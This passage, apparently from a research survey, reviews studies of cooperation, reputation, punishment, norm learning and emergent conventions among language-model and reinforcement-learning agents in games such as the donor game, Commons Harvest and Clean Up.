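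In simulations with rule-based and learning agents, trust also arises when agents can respond to experience. In *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions* (2022), a population of investors, trustworthy trustees and untrustworthy trustees could reach high levels of trust and trustworthiness once investors could make their investments conditional. In *Decoding trust* (2023), trust and trustworthiness emerged among Q-learning agents, including on a lattice, but broke down when agents acted at random too often instead of following what they had learned.

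Results for language models are mixed. Human investors typically send about half their money, even in one-off games. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that models came close to human investors in a single game but less so in a repeated one. In the repeated game, only Claude in its default mode opened as people do, by sending over 60 per cent, and the models returned significantly different amounts from people. The amount sent also may not measure trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people sometimes send money even when the trustee isn't allowed to return any. A generous model may likewise be giving the money away.

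### Ten generations of language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models would develop indirect reciprocity in the donor game without a built-in reputation rule. Each run used 12 agents that all ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o, and went as follows:

1. Each agent reads the rules and writes a one-sentence strategy.
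2. The agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, always with a new partner and alternating between donor and recipient. The donor gives up any amount, and the recipient gets twice that.
3. Before deciding, the donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor, what the partner in that exchange had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back.
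4. The six agents with the most resources survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions of their own. The process runs for ten generations.

The agents didn't know how many rounds there were, so they couldn't plan to refuse to give in the last one. Receiving in the final round is an advantage, so each generation played the game twice so that every agent had that advantage once. Because gains compound, the average agent finishes with 30,720 units if every donor gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives anything.

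Averaged over five runs, only the Claude populations improved from generation to generation, but two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. In those two, first-generation agents gave 44 and 47 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails to develop when initial generosity is below some threshold, though five runs are far too few to establish one. Resources fell in all five GPT-4o runs, but the decline was tiny in absolute terms because they started so low. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed.

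The strategies also became more generous among Claude agents and less generous among GPT-4o agents. One first-generation Claude agent opened by giving 40 per cent. One from the tenth generation opened with 62 per cent and then mostly matched what the recipient had given, but reduced its donation further if the recipient had given less than 24 per cent. The GPT-4o agents from the same generations opened with 20 per cent and 6 per cent respectively.

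Cooperation may have spread partly because generous agents were more likely to survive. In the best Claude run, survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of the ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents less generous. The trend in generosity could therefore come partly from how each model rewrites a strategy. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out, and includes a neutral condition without selection to separate the two effects in its own market. A similar test in the donor game would choose survivors at random and check whether Claude's donations still rise.

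There is better evidence that information about third parties mattered. When donors saw only one step back instead of three, cooperation among Claude agents rose less, and the weak improvement among Gemini agents disappeared. This fits the theory of standing, in which an observer has to know whom a donor refused, but agents with a longer record also know more about how generous the population is. Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern.

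Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version with costly punishment, in which a donor could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Average resources rose for Claude, fell sharply for Gemini and barely changed for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters, which destroyed much of what they had. Claude agents punished in 0.06 per cent, which with six donors a round is about four times in the whole experiment. So few punishments can hardly have caused Claude's gains. The threat may have been enough, the mention of punishment may have changed the strategies agents wrote, or the five runs may have happened to go well.

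### Newer models and gossip

These results cover three models from 2024, and the ranking doesn't seem to carry over to newer models from the same companies. In Zúñiga Bolívar's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four newer models, whereas the company's 2024 model came last in the donor game. The comparison is loose because the games differed and the tournament prompts assigned each agent an attitude.

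Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ran the donor game with eight models and without the official record. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did, but the recipient could post a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers prompted each agent to pursue its own interest. They proved that if the game has a known last round, self-interested agents should never help, even with full information. In a game that continues indefinitely, gossip can sustain cooperation if a reward one round later is worth at least *c*/*b* of the same reward now.

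| Model | Cooperation without gossip (%) | Cooperation with gossip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |

These figures come from the game without a fixed end. When the agents knew which round was the last, the reasoning models (the first four in the table) mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping. The reasoning models came closer to what the theory recommends in both versions of the game. But the reported scores imply that each agent acted as donor only four times, so the experiment shows how models respond to being told that a game is endless, not whether cooperation lasts. It also doesn't show agents discovering reputation-based cooperation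 through learning alone, which *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) distinguishes from coordinating agents that are already capable, as gossip does here. CoopEval found that reputation helped models less than repeated meetings with the same partner did.

Agents can lie when they gossip, so Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they checked messages against their own experience and stopped helping agents that had refused them. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't say which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Telling the agents that 1 was positive helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with full messages.

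## Agents that learn by trial and error in a shared world

In the donor game, an agent helps by picking the action labelled "help", but a fisher who wants to spare a shared pond has to decide where to fish, when to stop and what to do about its neighbours. Since 2017, researchers have studied problems like the fisher's by putting reinforcement-learning agents in grid worlds, simple video games played on a board of squares. The agents have to learn how to cooperate while learning whether it benefits them.

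### Dilemmas that unfold over time

A grid world of this kind is a Markov game, which has five parts:

- a set of states, each a complete description of the board;
- an observation for each agent, usually the squares near it;
- a list of actions for each agent, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam;
- a rule that gives the probability of every possible next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
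- a reward for each agent at each step.

An agent's policy gives the probability of each action for each observation. If all agents keep to their policies from a starting state $s_0$, agent *i* can expect a total reward of

$$V_i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{i,t}\right]$$

where γ is the weight on the future. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one.

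Leibo and colleagues used these totals to define a sequential social dilemma. The researcher sorts policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, has pairs of them play whole games, and enters the average totals in the payoff table of a two-player game. R, P, T and S, familiar from Axelrod's tournaments, are then the payoffs for whole games instead of single moves. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S) gives agents a reason to defect. The condition on 2R means that two agents can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

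In Gathering, a two-player game by Leibo and colleagues, agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Each apple reappears a fixed number of steps after it is eaten. Two hits remove a rival for a while, but the shooter gets no reward for this. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often if apples came back slowly or if removal lasted longer. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone, since neither could have eaten them all. Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies trained with plentiful apples against aggressive ones trained with scarce apples, and most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent never gets against an aggressive one.

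In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting means hunting alone. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture or the distance was larger. Some learned to find each other before chasing the prey, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner.

Both games contain prisoner's dilemmas, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behavior takes more skill. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, while in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table leaves out how hard each choice is to carry out.

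More patient agents, those with a higher γ, defected more in Gathering and Wolfpack. This is surprising because cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma requires agents to care enough about the future. In Gathering, at least, the reason is that firing takes time now but brings extra apples later, and the apples grow back whatever anyone does. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future over short-term temptation. The two results are compatible, because patience favours restraint only when greed leaves the greedy agent worse off later.

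### Why learners empty the commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) made those later losses part of the game. In its version of Gathering, now usually called Commons Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are growing within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step (%) |
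|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 10 |

A patch that agents have eaten bare stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps.

Suppose one apple is left in a patch, with twelve bare squares around it where apples could grow. An agent that eats the apple gets 1 point immediately. If the agent leaves it, the first new apple appears after about nine steps on average, and growth then speeds up. An agent that has the patch to itself therefore gains by waiting, and Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent learned to harvest sustainably.

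With twelve agents on the map, waiting is much less attractive. The next agent to come by may eat the apple anyway, and if the patch does recover, each agent can expect only about a twelfth of the new apples. Much of the benefit also comes late, and with γ at 0.99, an apple 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of one now. The agent also has to learn by trial and error that eating the last apple leads to going hungry, even though hundreds of moves by twelve agents come in between. Its reward reflects only what it eats, so it doesn't include the loss to the other eleven.

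The groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, the agents moved at random and gathered plenty of apples, partly because they were too unskilled to use up the supply. They then became so efficient that the apples ran out about halfway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many as in the first phase. The harvest recovered from about the 1,500th game because the agents had learned to use the beam, which removed its target from the map for 25 steps. With fewer agents on the map, the apples had time to grow back.

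Perolat and colleagues call this last phase "maturity", although the group harvested only slightly more than it had before the collapse, and did so through constant conflict. The agents fired to get rid of competitors, and nothing suggests that they singled out those who over-harvested, so this was not a norm of restraint.

Agents also used the beam to establish private property. When only one of the twelve agents could fire it, that agent kept the others out of one area and harvested there sustainably. The others emptied the rest of the map and earned less. When all agents could fire, walled regions with a single entrance made incomes much more unequal, because the first agent to learn how to guard an entrance could keep a region for itself. On a map where one region was more fertile than the others, the early winner kept its advantage.

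### Guilt and envy

In Clean Up, agents have to work to keep apples growing, rather than hold back from picking them as in Commons Harvest. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, had five agents collect apples in a field that depended on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows the growth of apples, and each game starts with so much waste that nothing grows until an agent cleans. An agent collects no apples while it is away cleaning, but those who stay in the field benefit from its work. This makes Clean Up a public goods game. Ordinary learners failed at it, as they did at Harvest, the researchers' version of the commons game.

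Hughes and colleagues' remedy was to change what the agents want. They used an economic model of people who dislike unequal outcomes, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. With *N* agents, agent *i* learns from the adjusted reward

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The α term crudely models envy by penalizing an agent for having less than others, and the β term crudely models guilt by penalizing it for having more. Since agents rarely eat at the same moment, the comparison uses a running total of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

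These values make envy far more powerful than guilt. If one agent has 10 points and the other four have none, guilt reduces the leader's 10 points to 9.5, while envy lowers each of the others from 0 to −12.5. In both games, agents could also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. An envious agent that fines the leader goes from −12.5 to −4.75, even though it now envies the three bystanders, who are one point ahead of it. It therefore has an immediate motive to punish that ordinary learners lack.

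Hughes and colleagues tested the two feelings separately:

| Agents feel | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement; two of the five agents regularly clean | Small improvement |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent in five |

Guilt works in Clean Up because a guilty agent soon discovers that cleaning, which produces apples for the others, relieves the guilt. In Harvest no single action has such a clear effect. Envy works in Harvest because the fine arrives while an agent is taking too much, hundreds of steps before the patch is bare. In Clean Up a fine can make free-riding less pleasant, but it doesn't help the free-rider learn how to clean. When the researchers delayed the feelings, the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that it depends on timing.

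Both remedies have drawbacks. The envious agents in Harvest lost a large share of the apples' value to fines. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if most of the group felt it. The researchers also assumed away the second-order free-rider problem by building the motive to punish into the envious agents' reward.

Each agent also has to see what all the others earn, which is unrealistic for agents with different owners. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports that independent learners still fail in these games, and proposes a method that doesn't need this information. Each agent observes what another sees and does, and estimates how well off it would itself be in that position. The estimate matches the other's true reward if both want the same things. If they don't, an agent that wants apples may judge a neighbour without any to be badly off, even though the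 neighbour doesn't want them.

### Punishment between learners

The fines in Harvest worked because the agents already had a motive to impose them. Dasgupta and Musolesi examined whether learners would punish to improve their reputation instead. Five agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, ten rounds at a time. After each round, players could punish their own partner (direct punishment), or randomly chosen outsiders could punish each player (third-party punishment). A punisher gave up 10 points to take 3 from its target. Punishing a defector improved the punisher's public reputation, and in some versions agents chose their partners by reputation.

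The punisher also got a reward if the target had defected. When the reward was 7 points, punishing a defector meant a net loss of 3, no population learned to do it, and cooperation failed in every version. When the reward was 12 points, punishers gained a net 2 points and cooperation emerged in every version. So reputation and the choice of partners weren't enough to make agents accept a 3-point loss. The successful populations didn't solve the second-order free-rider problem, because the experimenters rewarded them for punishing.

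In the successful populations, third-party punishment produced slightly more cooperation, but direct punishment left agents richer. Under direct punishment, where agents judged their own partners, they punished cooperators a great deal at first. They learned to punish only defectors while defectors were still common, and once most agents cooperated, they punished less than agents in any other population. Under third-party punishment, agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, perhaps because cooperation spread so early that they had too few defectors to learn from.

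The rules of the experiment defined which punishments were just. In other work, agents have to learn for themselves what their group disapproves of.

### Learning that shapes other learners

Independent learners ignore how other agents will react to their actions. One way to use these reactions is to apply tit for tat in grid worlds. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes how Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had agents learn a cooperative and a defecting policy and switch between them depending on how the partner behaved.

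Jakob Foerster and colleagues went further in 2018 with a method called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) describes its central step, which is to differentiate through the opponent's anticipated learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ in whatever direction increases its own total $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead increases

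$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\partial \theta_2}\right)$$

where the second argument is the opponent's policy after it has taken a learning step of size η. The agent can then choose a policy partly for what it teaches the opponent. Tit for tat, for example, teaches a learning opponent that cooperation pays.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, point out that such methods have to assume how the opponent learns, and that the assumption is inconsistent if the opponent is also trying to shape its partner. Other methods avoid this by having slow learners watch fast ones over many updates, but someone has to assign the two roles. Weis and colleagues found that neither the assumption nor the assigned roles are necessary. Their agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half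 against another learner and half against simple rule-based agents with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing. Both learning methods tested led to cooperation.

Weis and colleagues took the process apart to see why:

1. Agents that meet many different opponents learn to work out from the first rounds whom they are playing, and to adapt within the match.
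2. An agent that adapts in this way is open to extortion. A new learner trained against a frozen copy of one got it to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. When two extortioners played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforced the change.

The researchers then removed the simple opponents and, in a separate test, told the agents whom they were facing. Both changes led to mutual defection. The original finding is the most interesting recent result on independent learners because it requires only ordinary training with varied opponents. Extortion also leads to a better outcome here than it did among Press and Dyson's fixed strategies. However, the result comes from a two-player game with two actions. In Clean Up, an agent that stops cleaning to pressure one free-rider also hurts everyone else, so the mechanism may not carry over to groups.

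### Trained agents among strangers

Agents that have learned together for millions of steps may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind that measjust how well agents do with others. Researchers first train a population on a map in any way they like. The test then mixes members of that population with agents they have never met, and the score is the average reward of only the researchers' agents.

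In "resident" tests, the trained agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In "visitor" tests, they are the minority and may have to fit in with local customs, such as those of Clean Up agents that clean only when others do. A third kind fills the map with copies of a single agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 250 tests on over 50 maps and added games in which players have different roles.

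The 2021 results showed why giving every agent the group's average reward isn't a sufficient remedy. In Clean Up, only agents trained this way did significantly better than agents that moved at random. But across all the games they did worse than selfish agents. In some games, they had trained only with cooperators, and defectors exploited them in the tests. Agents that trained directly on a test to maximise their own reward also did not always get the best scores in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, even though this training should have given them an advantage.

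A public contest using four of the games followed in 2023. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation on 51 unseen tests, and eight of them beat the best earlier system. The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand, including one for telling teammates from strangers. High-scoring teams often left the strangers badly off, which did not affect their scores. In one recording, two agents from the same team remove the only outsider and then divide the territory between them. The two best teams did very well in some games and very badly in others.

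Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used the contest's records to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had labelled every test with the social abilities it required. Higher-scoring entries did particularly well on tests that required none of the abilities in the analysis, and some lower-scoring ones seemed better at reciprocity and at following conventions. These estimates are rough because some abilities were required in only a few tests, and because the labels for teaching and sanctioning applied to exactly the same tests. The contest therefore can't show whether any of the agents were good at sanctioning in particular. Its successor in 2024 used language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that these agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled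 when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

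## Learning which behaviour a group expects

In most of the punishment experiments described so far, the researchers decided in advance what counted as an offence. Newcomers to a real group have to learn this from what its members object to. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents reinforcement-learning agents that do the same, a design called the Classifier Norm Model.

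### Predicting disapproval

The agents live in a grid world and can zap each other with a beam. One zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and costs it 10 points. The agents learn what to punish as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. All agents have access to the whole record.
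2. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a separate neural network that takes the image an agent saw just before its decision and estimates the probability *p* that a member of the group would fire.
3. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its own classifier predicted disapproval and a penalty if it didn't.
4. The agent learns to maximise its ordinary reward plus this extra term, which is

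$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } p \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } p < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap} \end{cases}$$

The bonus gives agents a motive to punish, so this design assumes away the second-order free-rider problem, as Hughes and colleagues' envious agents did. But it doesn't specify what the agents punish. Early in training they fire more or less at random. If they happen to hit agents of one colour slightly more often, the classifiers learn that pattern and the bonus rewards agents for following it, which strengthens the pattern.

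A classifier that works from a single image can recognise an offence only if it leaves a visible trace. In both of the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, an agent's colour therefore shows what it has recently done. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of 384 patches that grow red, green or blue berries, and any agent can replant a patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more patches it occupies, so a field of one colour produces about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry, the other half get 2 for a green one, and any other berry is worth 1. To get the larger harvest, the group has to agree on a colour, but each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so grey agents are mostly free-riders.

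The other game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind exceeds the other, so agents do not speed up growth by cleaning both equally.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game ten times. In both games, agents with classifiers earned more in total than ordinary learners, even after losses from punishment. The leading colour covered more than half the field on average in the berry game, and the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution in the cleaning game. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the gains didn't come from less fighting, but the agents zapped different targets. In the berry game, free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour were more likely to be zapped than those that planted the leading one, so an agent could lower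 its risk by switching to the leading colour.

Results varied widely between runs, and some populations settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. Each berry in a blue field is worth 1 point to every agent, compared with an average of 1.5 in a red or green field. A blue field still yields more than twice as many points as an evenly mixed one, because its berries grow much faster. The blue runs fit Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In these runs, the agents settled on blue because of chance events early on.

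In the main experiments, the classifiers stopped learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue in the cleaning game, collective return rose sharply and then fell. They suggest two possible reasons for the fall. Stray zaps may still have hit agents that had begun to clean, which would teach the classifiers to expect punishment for cleaning. Or the classifiers may have run out of examples of free-riding once it became rare and lost the ability to recognise it, which would let it return. If the second explanation is right, the norm failed for much the same reason as in Axelrod's metanorms game, where vengefulness drifted once nobody defected. Stopping the classifiers' learning prevents the decline, but it also means the agents can't revise their idea of an offence if conditions change.

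In another test, each classifier learned only from the zaps its own agent had observed. These agents still earned more than ordinary learners but less than agents with the public record, probably because they had far fewer examples. The exact size of the bonus and penalty mattered less. When Vinitsky and colleagues lowered them in the cleaning game from 1 and 2 points to 0.9 each, less than the value of an apple, collective return fell only slightly.

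Because of the reliance on colour, agents in the berry game at first learned to keep replanting berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by letting agents keep their colour for longer as one berry came to dominate.

### Taboos with no purpose

Some norms protect people from harm that they would struggle to discover for themselves. Cooks in some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to maize, usually without being able to explain why. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. Some food taboos, however, seem to have no effect on health. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) that a pointless taboo can help agents learn a useful one.

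Groups of eight agents from a population of 12 gathered berries of 24 colours, earning 4 points per berry. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, reducing the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it had little chance of identifying the cause.

Agents could also give up 20 points to take 35 from another agent. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others until one of them punished it. The punisher received 35 points, a net gain of 15. Punishing an agent that hadn't broken a taboo brought no reward, so the group lost 55 points in total instead of 20. A third set of populations had the same taboo and one on a harmless berry.

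Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. With a taboo, agents first learned not to punish the innocent, then to punish offenders, and then to avoid the forbidden berries, because they had nothing to fear until others could punish reliably. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, led to more offences and more punishment early in training. Later, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with one, although twice as many colours were forbidden, and they were consistently better at avoiding the poison. Some populations with one taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, which didn't happen in populations with two.

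Köster and colleagues attribute this advantage to practice. To punish an offender, an agent has to recognise it, approach it and aim, whichever berry it ate, so each offence against the pointless rule also trains agents to enforce the useful one. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, because there were more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it didn't grow steadily with difficulty.

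Total reward was higher with the extra taboo only in the middle of training, most clearly in the third and fourth of ten equal periods. The 2022 version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, describes the effect more simply as an improvement in overall returns. In both versions the agents learned to enforce and obey taboos. The 2020 experiment doesn't explain where taboos come from, because the environment marked the offenders and rewarded the agents that punished them.

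### Pointless rules as a test of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already proposed that pointless rules are also useful because members can watch how the group enforces them and judge whether it would enforce the important ones too. Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers is mocked for it.

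In the simulations, 100 agents meet in pairs. In each pair, one agent is the potential victim of an outsider who may break a rule, and the other is a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. A silly rule has no effect on the victim's score. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't, so agents benefit from membership only if more than half the members are punishers. Agents don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from the members they meet, and they can leave the group permanently if it looks too low.

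The silly rules add encounters without replacing any important ones. If nine rules in ten are silly, an agent observes ten members for every encounter in which it could lose something. The extra observations are most useful to agents that are unsure. If an agent's estimate of the share of members who punish is 0.6 and rests on the equivalent of two observations, meeting one non-punisher lowers it to 0.4. If the same estimate rests on the equivalent of fifty observations, it falls only to 0.59.

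When 60 per cent of members were punishers but agents had little confidence in enforcement, silly rules kept groups together. When nine in ten rules were silly, about 75 per cent of groups survived for 250 periods, with an average of 50 members. When groups with fewer silly rules survived, they lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members because they would have lost points by staying.

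Both benefits depend on punishers losing little by enforcing the rules. In every encounter, punishers give up a small number of points to show that they are punishers. When members already trusted enforcement, silly rules added only this loss. At 0.02 points per encounter, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed, while those with the fewest kept their size. With 60 per cent punishers, an important encounter gains a member an average of 0.1 points, as the member is the victim half the time. If nine rules in ten are silly, a punisher loses 0.2 points to signalling for each important encounter, twice what it gains.

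The model also assumes that whoever enforces silly rules enforces important ones too. If a group mocked odd arrows but tolerated theft, newcomers who saw the mockery would wrongly believe they were protected from theft.

### Agreeing on a name

Conventions, such as the shared names that agents settle on in the naming game, need no punishment. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran that game with 24 language-model agents and ten names. Each agent saw its own last five encounters, and the prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a population. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the population agreed on one name within about 15 rounds. The older Llama 2 took longer. Agreement also emerged with 200 agents and with 26 names.

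To see how agreement comes about, Flint Ashery and colleagues studied a version with only two names, Q and M. If a Llama 3.1 agent's first encounter was a match, it repeated the name 99.4 per cent of the time, and if the encounter failed, it switched to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time. Agents that always followed this rule would never agree, because whenever one playing Q met one playing M, both would switch, leaving the number playing each name unchanged. Agreement must therefore depend on the exceptions and on how agents respond to longer histories.

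Those responses favour one letter over the other. An agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M picks M next in 85 per cent of cases. If the two letters are swapped throughout, it picks Q in only 45 per cent. Agents showed no significant preference in their first two choices, but by the third they picked M 56 per cent of the time, and from there M's lead tended to grow. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, a preference that emerges in the population although individual agents start without one. They found it in all four models. Individual preferences can also decide the outcome. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which single agents already favoured.

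To test how firmly the conventions held, Flint Ashery and colleagues waited until a population had agreed on Q or M, then added committed agents that always used the other name. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the population was using. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The 2 per cent figure comes from Llama 3, where one committed agent in a population of 48 was enough. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert, so the models are hard to compare. Llama 3.1 populations that started with the less favoured name abandoned it even without committed agents.

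### Why large populations choose the same word

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) examined how the bias changes with population size, using four models and eleven pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive, but an agent with two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues therefore extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for each memory, then simulated agents that chose words using these probabilities.

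For very large populations, they could also replace the simulation with an equation. If $s_m$ is the share of agents with memory *m*, and $T_{ab \to m}$ is the probability that an agent with memory *a* has memory *m* after meeting one with memory *b*, then

$$\frac{ds_m}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} T_{ab \to m}\, s_a s_b - s_m$$

Agents leave memory *m* when they have a new encounter, and others enter it through encounters between agents with any possible pair of memories. The equation is deterministic, so a population that starts with empty memories always follows the same path. For most pairs of words, everyone ends up using the same word. Agreement on the other word is sometimes also stable, but a population that starts with empty memories never reaches it.

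Chance has more influence in small populations, where whichever word gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills most agents' memories. In large populations these early accidents cancel out, and slight biases in how agents respond decide the result. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with population size, from 63 per cent at the smallest of four sizes to 72, 98 and 100 per cent. However, large Llama 3.1 populations often failed to agree at all when the pair was "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

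A single agent's preferences do not reliably predict these outcomes. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", yet populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". Testing one agent, or even a small group, for bias can therefore give the wrong result for a large population. Flint and colleagues studied only populations of identical models that meet at random, so the effect may be weaker where different models mix.

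### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that language models were probably trained on accounts of experiments like this one and may be reproducing the published results. They showed 14 models the rules and asked what the game resembled, what to do after a success and how play would develop. Most identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would settle on one action. Disguising the names wouldn't prevent this, because the models could still recognise the game's structure. They also argue that the program makes agreement trivial, since two agents that match drop every other name from their lists.

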